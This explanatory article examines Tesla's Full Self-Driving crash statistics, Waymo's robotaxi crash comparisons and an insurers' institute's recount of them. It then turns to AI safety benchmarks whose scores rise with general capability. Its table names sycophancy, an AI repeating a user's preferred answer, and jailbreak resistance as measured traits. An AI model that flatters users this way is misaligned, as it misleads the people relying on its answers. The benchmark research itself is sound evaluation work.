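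The newer figure is equivalent to "seven times safer". A car that travels seven times as far between crashes has one-seventh as many crashes per mile, or about 86% fewer. Traveling ten times as far between crashes would mean 90% fewer.

### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla records a "major collision" when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Tesla explains on its website that, to compare its cars with American drivers in general, it estimates a national rate by dividing all the miles driven in the US by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes. A crash qualifies for the sample if police reported it and at least one passenger vehicle was towed away.

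Many cars need a tow truck even though no airbag has opened. Tesla also counts every vehicle in the sampled crashes toward the national crash rate, including any that were driven away. If two cars collide, no airbag opens, and one of them is towed, both cars count toward the national rate. If one of them were a Tesla using FSD, the collision would not be included in Tesla's own count of major collisions.

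The same federal data show which crashes set off airbags. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average vehicle. By that measure, Teslas using the company's driver-assistance systems travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, rather than ten times as far. Two other researchers checked his work and agreed.

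In November 2025 Tesla removed cars using Autopilot from its calculation. Autopilot is an older, simpler system meant for highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. The change reduced Tesla's claim from tenfold to sevenfold, but the company still compared crashes that set off airbags with crashes that required a tow truck. If that mismatch inflates the new figure as much as it did the old one, the adjusted figure is a little over twofold.

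Tesla says it chose the database of tow-away crashes because it judged them closest in severity to its own major collisions. It had considered two others, one made up mostly of crashes that only damaged property and one limited to fatal crashes. That is a reasonable argument for using the database, but it does not explain why Tesla counted every crash in it instead of only those in which an airbag opened. Tesla accepts that its assumptions could skew the national average in either direction. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the federal counts are too low, which makes FSD's advantage look smaller. Tesla still calls the benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable". It did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

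### Why even three is not established

Benedetti warned that his corrected figure does not mean FSD is three times safer, because Tesla's method has other faults. Of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters, 10 called the results misleading marketing.

One of those faults is that Teslas are newer than the cars they are compared with, averaging 4.1 years old against 12.8 for the US fleet. Almost every manufacturer has added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring in recent years, so a new car of nearly any make should be safer than the national average.

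Drivers also decide when to switch FSD on. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid such systems in complicated traffic, and Tesla's data show that owners use FSD mostly on highways. The miles driven with FSD therefore tend to be easier than the miles people drive themselves.

When FSD meets a hard situation, the driver can intervene. If FSD fails to notice a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, Tesla records no crash. Former employees who labelled video for Tesla told Reuters that they had seen drivers take over at the last second in such cases. Tesla's figures therefore compare people driving with FSD to people driving without it. That is a sensible way to judge the product Tesla sells now, but it provides little evidence about whether the software could drive alone, as Musk has said it soon will.

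Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds, but that period determines which crashes a company must report, not which ones the software caused, so Tesla has some grounds for a shorter one. However, Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that people can take much longer than five seconds to respond to unexpected danger. If a driver takes over from FSD and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla does not attribute the crash to FSD.

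Some severe crashes may never reach Tesla's database, because they destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Police would still record such a crash, so it could count in the national average but not in Tesla's figures. Fatal crashes are rare compared with airbag crashes, so the missing crashes probably change the overall ratio only slightly. They matter more for judging whether FSD prevents deaths, and Tesla does not publish a figure for that.

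All five problems make FSD look safer than it is, though nobody outside Tesla has the data to say by how much. Koopman credits Tesla for counting crashes regardless of fault. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving without it.

### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

On its website, Tesla also compares cars using FSD with Teslas driven by hand, and calls this "the most direct and statistically valid comparison". This comparison removes the tow-truck problem and much of the difference in age. Koopman worked through the highway figures from November 2025. The average US vehicle went 1.5 million miles between major collisions, a Tesla driven by hand with its safety features working went 5 million, and a Tesla on FSD went 8.9 million. By Tesla's measure, a Tesla with FSD off was already more than three times as safe as the average vehicle, and turning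 FSD on improved the figure by a factor of 1.8.

Tesla has since published much more detail in *Article 39*, the evidence it assembled for European regulators. The document is named after the provision of EU law under which Tesla is seeking exemptions. It covers January to October 2025, and the table below compares FSD in North America with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features.

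| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of hand-driven miles | FSD: airbag crashes per million miles | Hand-driven, North America | Hand-driven, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Across all roads in North America, manually driven Teslas had 2.5 times as many airbag crashes per mile as Teslas on FSD. Part of that gap comes from FSD driving a larger share of its miles on highways. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the human drivers, with its crash rate on each type of road unchanged, the ratio would have been 1.9.

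Tesla's most detailed data suggest that drivers crash about half as often with FSD on, but this may overstate the benefit. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or driving difficulty, and that the results are not "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". It also limited the FSD group, but not the hand-driven group, to cars with its newest computer.

The last column matters most to a European regulator. People driving Teslas by hand on European highways had airbag crashes at the same rate as FSD did on American highways, and the difference on local roads was small enough that it could be due to chance. European roads are safer for everyone, so FSD might do better there than in America, but these figures can't show this.

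Tesla had less direct evidence from Europe before approval. Its trained operators drove about 793,000 miles on FSD in eight countries with no collision that Tesla attributed to the system. At the 2025 crash rate of ordinary Tesla owners in Europe, the chance of driving that far without an airbag crash is about 80%. At twice that rate it is still 64%, so the test was not severe in Mayo's sense. The 230,000 staged encounters in six cities are more informative for regulators, because the car could fail and sometimes did. It passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed roughly 75, none of which Tesla classed as safety-critical.

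When Tesla published the evidence in September 2026, it added a figure from customers in five European countries. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that they had driven 102 million kilometres on FSD with 4.1 times fewer crashes. At the usual European rate, hand-driven Teslas would have had only about 18 airbag crashes over that distance, so if the claim refers to airbag crashes, it is based on a handful of them.

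### The figures in Europe

European regulators have to approve a system like FSD before a company can offer it. Tesla applied through the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. According to Electrek, Tesla wrote to the agency in November 2024, linking to its safety report and claiming that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". The RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 and is now seeking EU-wide approval on Tesla's behalf.

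The RDW approved FSD as driver assistance. Tesla had asked for five exemptions from the UN regulation on such systems. Tesla wanted the car to begin manoeuvres itself on both city streets and highways, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. It also wanted the car to sometimes exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

Reuters later obtained Tesla's correspondence with several regulators, and its *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes how the company used its public statistics in the Netherlands and Sweden. The Chinese outlet 新浪科技 summarises that story more fully, including the agencies' replies, in *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026). The RDW said that it does not rely on marketing claims or outside statistics, and that it had tested the system itself on public roads and test tracks and audited the data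 Tesla collected. It would not say whether it had checked the American safety figures. According to Tesla's European evidence, the two organisations spent several months auditing the collision data, including whether Tesla had correctly recorded which crashes happened on FSD.

The Dutch approval therefore probably depended on better evidence than "10x safer", but outsiders cannot confirm this. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Reuters found emails in which Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. Almost five months after the approval, Tesla published its evidence, which shows what the company argued but not how the RDW judged it.

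Other emails raise doubts about the agency's independence. European rules require the manufacturer to pay for the review. In April 2025 Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months' work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the agency "might adjust or reduce the required effort". The RDW also offered to watch some tests remotely after Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough. The emails show that Tesla applied pressure and the RDW made concessions, but not that the RDW overlooked a failed test.

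Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish officials slides with the sevenfold claim and a claim that wider use of FSD could save 32,000 lives. The second estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the US, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. A Swedish official replied that his agency looks at more than attractive summary figures.

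Norway's road agency told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make Full Self-Driving look safer than it looks in the data regulators are reviewing, Reuters reported. The drivers had written to demand the system's approval, and some had quoted Tesla's figures. Regulators in several countries were frustrated that Tesla had publicly encouraged owners to lobby them, according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*. The figures seem to have persuaded customers more than they persuaded the specialists who had better data.

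Those specialists have since obtained at least one change. Several regulators had complained that FSD tends to speed, and France's transport minister gave speeding as one reason for refusing to approve it. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the RDW approved a package of changes Tesla had requested in November 2026. The software may now exceed a speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. EU countries may vote on the system on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. Approval needs the support of 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population.

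### Redacted crash reports and the senators' letter

Americans who want to check Tesla's claims could start with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Lambert (2026) calculates in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla files about 85% of the reports involving driver assistance, nearly 4,000 so far. He accepts that this may only reflect how many miles its customers drive with the systems on. But Tesla has withheld the narrative from 99.9% of its reports, and the software version and operating conditions from nearly all of them.

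In October 2025, a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane in Florida, and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Popa writes that Tesla's reports confirm a driver-assistance system was on, but the company blacked out its account of the events and the software version, so readers cannot learn why either car stopped.

Tesla says the redacted details are confidential business information. A competitor might learn something from a software version, but it is less clear what it would gain from a plain description of a collision. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota also have trade secrets, yet they withhold almost none of their descriptions. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a weak explanation for redaction on this scale.

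On 16 June 2026 two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, to ask whether the agency had tested Tesla's public claims for statistical soundness or requested the data behind them (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also asked about the five-second rule, the lost crash data and the redactions, and requested answers by 6 July. They urged NHTSA to make companies report their mileage, the number of vehicles they operate and the evidence for any public safety claim. The senators relied largely on Reuters and Koopman, so the letter adds political pressure more than new evidence.

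NHTSA had earlier avoided a question from Reuters about Tesla's safety claims by referring the news agency to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action against Tesla. NHTSA has four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot, including one into cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. These investigations are meant to find defects and will not establish whether FSD is seven times safer than a human driver.

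### Mistake or choice

Some faults in Tesla's figures are hard to correct, such as the effect of drivers switching FSD off before a difficult junction. But Tesla could have avoided comparing crashes counted by airbag deployment with crashes counted by towing, because the correct figures were in the federal data it was already using. The senators say this suggests that Tesla "may have intentionally chosen" the misleading comparison.

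Tesla may have made the original claim in July 2025 by honest mistake. That became much less likely after Koopman publicly pointed out the mismatch that November, since Tesla was still using the sevenfold figure with Swedish officials the following April. Tesla also states in its description of its method that the federal sample consists of tow-away crashes, so the company knew what it was comparing.

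Tesla also tracks a less flattering measure, the number of miles FSD drives between human interventions. Former employees told Reuters that screens in a Utah office displayed this number, and one said it went "up and down like the stock market". In its European evidence, Tesla mentions improvement in a similar measure but cites a study of driver fatigue that contains no such figures.

Other facts make simple deception a less likely explanation. Tesla's November 2025 revision lowered its headline claim. Its European evidence includes some unfavorable results, such as slightly more emergency braking on local roads than human drivers needed. No published document shows that anyone at Tesla chose the tow-away crashes to inflate the result.

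Tesla gave different safety figures to different audiences. It told investors and customers, who could not inspect the data, that FSD was "10x safer". A regulator that could refuse approval received comparisons by type of road, with margins of error and a list of weaknesses. Tesla could have made the more careful comparison its main public claim and still had good news to report, since it showed about half as many airbag crashes when FSD was on.

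After Reuters showed him the Swedish correspondence, Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council said Tesla should give its raw data to a university and make its claims after qualified researchers have checked them. Tesla's rival Waymo already works with outside researchers and publishes its crash comparisons in peer-reviewed journals.

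## Waymo's crash figures and an insurers' institute's check of them

Waymo also publishes safety figures to win people over. Its robotaxis carry paying passengers without a driver, so it needs the trust of riders, cities and the officials who issue permits. The Verge Today reported that when Waymo opened a public page of crash statistics in September 2024, polls showed falling support for self-driving cars, and Waymo hoped the page would help improve public opinion. Waymo writes that companies like it report even the most minor crashes "to demonstrate the trustworthiness of autonomous driving on public roads", although federal rules also require them to report crashes.

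Waymo's central claim is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same places. Unlike Tesla, Waymo gives outsiders enough data to repeat most of the calculation behind this claim. In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published their own count, and it supported the claim.

### Miles, benchmarks and severity

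Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It publishes the identification number of every report it counts, along with its driverless miles in each city. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and official traffic estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then weights the human rate toward the areas where its own cars drive most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Waymo's researchers have described these methods in peer-reviewed papers.

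Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its latest figures came out in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

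| Severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 80 | 437 |

The most striking figure, the 95% reduction, is also the least certain because it is based on only three crashes. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts an injury as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown until it has the report, so the count may still rise.

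Totals since the start of service can also hide recent changes. An earlier version of Waymo's page runs to December 2025. Comparing it with the latest version shows that the Los Angeles cars had 8 airbag crashes in their first 38 million miles and about 11 in the next 29 million, an increase from 0.21 to about 0.38 per million miles. Chance could explain this rise, and the new rate is still less than a third of the human benchmark of 1.23.

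### How the institute counted

Crash records for robotaxis were more complete than those for human drivers. Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers rarely report such minor contact, and about half of all their crashes are never reported to the police. The institute's researchers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), dealt with this mismatch in *Rise of the machines* by reading the crash reports one by one.

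1. They started with 1,692 federal reports on self-driving cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies sent updates and because General Motors and Cruise each reported Cruise's crashes. Removing these left 977 incidents.
2. They dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more had too little description to judge. That left 736.
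3. For each one they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, "absent expensive automation sensors and prominent names printed on the sides of vehicles". An airbag always counted. A person who complained of pain but left the scene usually did not. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.
4. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. They counted both groups, which made 159 crashes, or 22% of the 736.

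Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and in 64 of the 89 nobody was in the driver's seat. Those 64 crashes occurred over 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. In the same areas and years, again leaving out freeways, human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing for chance, Teoh and colleagues put the reduction between 60% and 75%.

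| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

The Austin result is based on two crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so the result provides almost no evidence about which is safer. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own count its cars there have 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

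### Where the check could have failed

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents the result as good news on a limited scale. Teoh and colleagues say that perhaps their main limitation is that they read the reports subjectively. The descriptions often lacked detail, and companies had redacted part of nearly all of them. The result depended heavily on which crashes were counted. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the "yes" cases would have given a rate 88% below it.

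For Waymo's cars to do no better than people, 203 of the 372 crashes would have had to qualify. The researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside, or 45%. One check suggests that the share they wrongly dismissed was much lower. Across all companies, 16% of the dismissed reports mentioned some police involvement, compared with 68% of the "yes" cases. Adding back 16% of Waymo's dismissed crashes would still leave its rate 44% below the human one.

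Waymo supplied the mileage voluntarily, but it would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one. The gap was even larger for injury crashes, at 81% fewer. Part of that gap exists because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries.

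The two studies disagree most about San Francisco. Before correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's human benchmark is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, the same rates that Teoh and colleagues found. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6, while theirs is 1.3. They averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's method probably gives the fairer comparison, but the choice affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. Using the institute's San Francisco figure, with the same correction for unreported injuries, would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%.

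Another possible objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than most cars on the road, which was also a weakness of Tesla's comparison. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

The institute has some ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had helped write a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers, and Waymo's page includes praise from another senior IIHS official. But Teoh and Kidd did not use Waymo's human benchmark or its method of sorting crashes, and they were free to publish an unfavourable result. Their test was severe in Mayo's sense, because a car as crash-prone as a human driver would very probably have failed it.

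The study ends in 2024, so it covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo has now driven. Teoh and colleagues warn that their result may not hold in new cities or for other companies. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Waymo's figures were favourable, so its openness does not show whether it would publish unfavourable ones. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that no other major robotaxi operator releases its driverless mileage. The unravelling theory predicts that Waymo's rivals will follow its example, but they have not. Waymo has also published benchmarks for outcomes it cannot yet judge, including deaths, and has committed to reporting on each once it has enough miles, which suggests that it is not simply choosing favourable numbers.

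### Why deaths are hard to assess

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash among the self-driving cars they studied, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. In their data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Self-driving cars with the same fatal crash rate would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes.

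A record of n miles without a fatal crash can rule out only fatal crash rates above about 3/n per mile. If fatal crashes happen independently at a true rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they would not reject satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3.

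Waymo's record over 50 million miles rules out fatal crash rates above 6 per 100 million miles, but that bound is nearly three times the human rate of 2.2. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the bound down to the human rate.

Waymo has since driven twice that far, and people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in one of the other cars died. Shaban reported that federal records listed no earlier fatal collision involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025).

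With these two fatal crashes instead of none, the upper bound is 6.3/n, or 2.3 per 100 million miles for the 271 million miles to June 2026. That is just above the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 6%. The evidence suggests fewer deaths but falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Waymo also says it has too few miles for a significant result.

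Those miles don't include a third death. In August 2026 a driver in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The law firm Reyes Law counts these three fatal crashes up to that month and finds no proof that a Waymo caused any of them. With all three included, Waymo would need about 350 million miles with no further fatal crash to show a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. At about 4 million miles a week, it would have reached that distance in late 2026.

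Leaving out crashes that other people caused would put Waymo's total at zero, but a fair comparison would also have to remove blameless drivers from the human figure. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result suggests which deaths the cars might prevent, but a simulation cannot reveal an unknown fault that would cause new ones.

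### School buses and other harms without a crash

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. These incidents do not affect Waymo's crash rate, because the cars hit nobody. The Austin school district documented 19 incidents and Atlanta's schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

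NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo refused to stop. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company said its recent software fixes were enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that cars that had stopped for a bus could start moving again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo said all of them had the new software by mid-November.

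On 12 January 2026, a Waymo again passed a stopped school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but nobody has published rates that would allow a comparison between Waymo and human drivers.

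In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the incidents had happened after the company declared the fix complete. Waymo answers that it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Its assurance in December that the buses were no longer a problem proved wrong, although its claim about crash rates held up. Outsiders could tell without Waymo's data because the school district had cameras on its buses.

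Two other recalls in 2026 concerned hazards that Waymo's crash comparison covers poorly or not at all. One was for cars that, according to NHTSA, might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The other, in June, was for nearly 4,000 cars that might drive into closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). According to NHTSA, this fault concerned freeways, and Waymo limited freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so even a serious crash in a freeway construction zone would not have changed its figures.

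A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can cause a death without hitting anyone. The Verge Today lists blocked ambulances among the complaints about robotaxis in general, but gives no count. In December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut, and the company suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Better crash statistics would not measure such delays, so fire and ambulance crews would have to log them.

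The collision in KQED's headline counts as a crash, but a reader learns little about it from the rate. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica ran into the road from between two vehicles near her school, and an empty Waymo hit her. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the car's speed as 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and reports minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). In its opening notice, NHTSA pointed to the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars nearby, which might have led a careful driver to go more slowly. Both federal investigations were still open when the agencies published these accounts.

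Waymo counts the girl's crash among 7 pedestrian injury crashes, and estimates that human drivers would have had 93. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive less safely than a careful person.

### The cost of waiting

If Waymo's cars are safer than the drivers they replace, keeping them off the road also hurts people. Waymo estimated in 2026 that, at more than 4 million miles a week, it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, suspending the cars for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a modelling study by the research organisation RAND, which compared releasing self-driving cars when they are slightly better than people with waiting years until they are much better, and found that releasing them earlier could prevent more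 harm.

The argument depends on robotaxi miles replacing human driving. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, and some riders would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before the benefit disappeared. If it drove two miles for each human mile, injury crashes would still fall by 64%.

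The case is weaker for companies that publish no mileage, because outsiders can't tell whether their cars are safer. The case also leaves out the effect of a disaster on public trust. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes were enough to shut down the programmes of Uber and Cruise, and a company's cars can't prevent injuries once it loses its permit.

The argument also doesn't settle disputes about smaller precautions. Austin's schools had asked for a pause only during school-run hours. In the first half of 2026 Waymo drove about 10.3 million miles in Austin, where by its own benchmark human drivers would have had 1.8 serious-injury crashes. If a fifth of those miles fell in the school-run hours, pausing then would have led to about a third of one additional serious crash in six months. That has to be weighed against the risk that a car passing a stopped bus hits a child, which neither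 Waymo nor the school district has estimated.

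## AI safety benchmarks that improve with general capability

Outsiders could check Waymo's main claim because police already record crashes. Nobody keeps a comparable public count of the harm AI language models do per conversation, so their developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers offer some scores as evidence of general capability, such as skill at mathematics, and others as evidence of safety. But many safety scores also rise when a model becomes more capable, so a developer can report progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

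### From greenwashing to safetywashing

In a short LessWrong post, *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) modelled the term "safetywashing" on greenwashing, giving the example of an oil company that spends little on a small butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. One reader recalled hearing the term in AI ethics circles in 2018. Scholl expected more people to pass off their projects as safety work as AI safety attracted more money and attention. He thought one new company was already doing so, because it called training models to operate other software the "safest path to general intelligence". He did not assume that everyone who does this is dishonest. He guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels do a little good, and that some of the people who put them up care about the environment.

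*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) applies the term to companies that exaggerate their commitment to safety, for example by choosing whichever approach to safety is most convenient. A reader objected that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word could become a way to attack people who hold a different view of it.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) narrowed the term to misrepresenting capability gains as safety gains, which researchers could test with numbers. *Safety Washing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses it to mean that current evaluations systematically overestimate models' safety, which can happen even if nobody misrepresents anything.

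### How Ren and colleagues measured it

Ren and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, asked how well a model's general capability predicts its score on each safety benchmark.

1. They took 26 chat models, which developers have trained to answer users, and scored them on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not had that training.
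2. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. This one number captured 71% of the variation among the chat models. They called it the capabilities score.
4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by their results on each of about 30 safety benchmarks, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

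An invented example with five models shows what such a correlation means.

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on safety benchmark X | Rank on safety benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For X, the ranks differ only for D and E, by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. For Y, S is 14 and the correlation is 30%. The more capable model did better on X in nine of the ten possible pairs, but on Y in only six. The maker of model E could expect a large improvement on X from replacing E with a model as capable as A, even without doing any work on safety.

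### What they found

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Sound judgements of everyday moral situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
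| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability. They treated correlations with capability below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The amount of computing used in training predicted many of the safety scores about as well as capability did.

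Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the study, had helped create several of the benchmarks in it. Three of them (HarmBench, WMDP and MACHIAVELLI, a test of harmful behaviour in text games) did well, and the study clearly reports that ETHICS did badly.

The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a safety measure tracks capability. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right a share a of the time, its Brier score is

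(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

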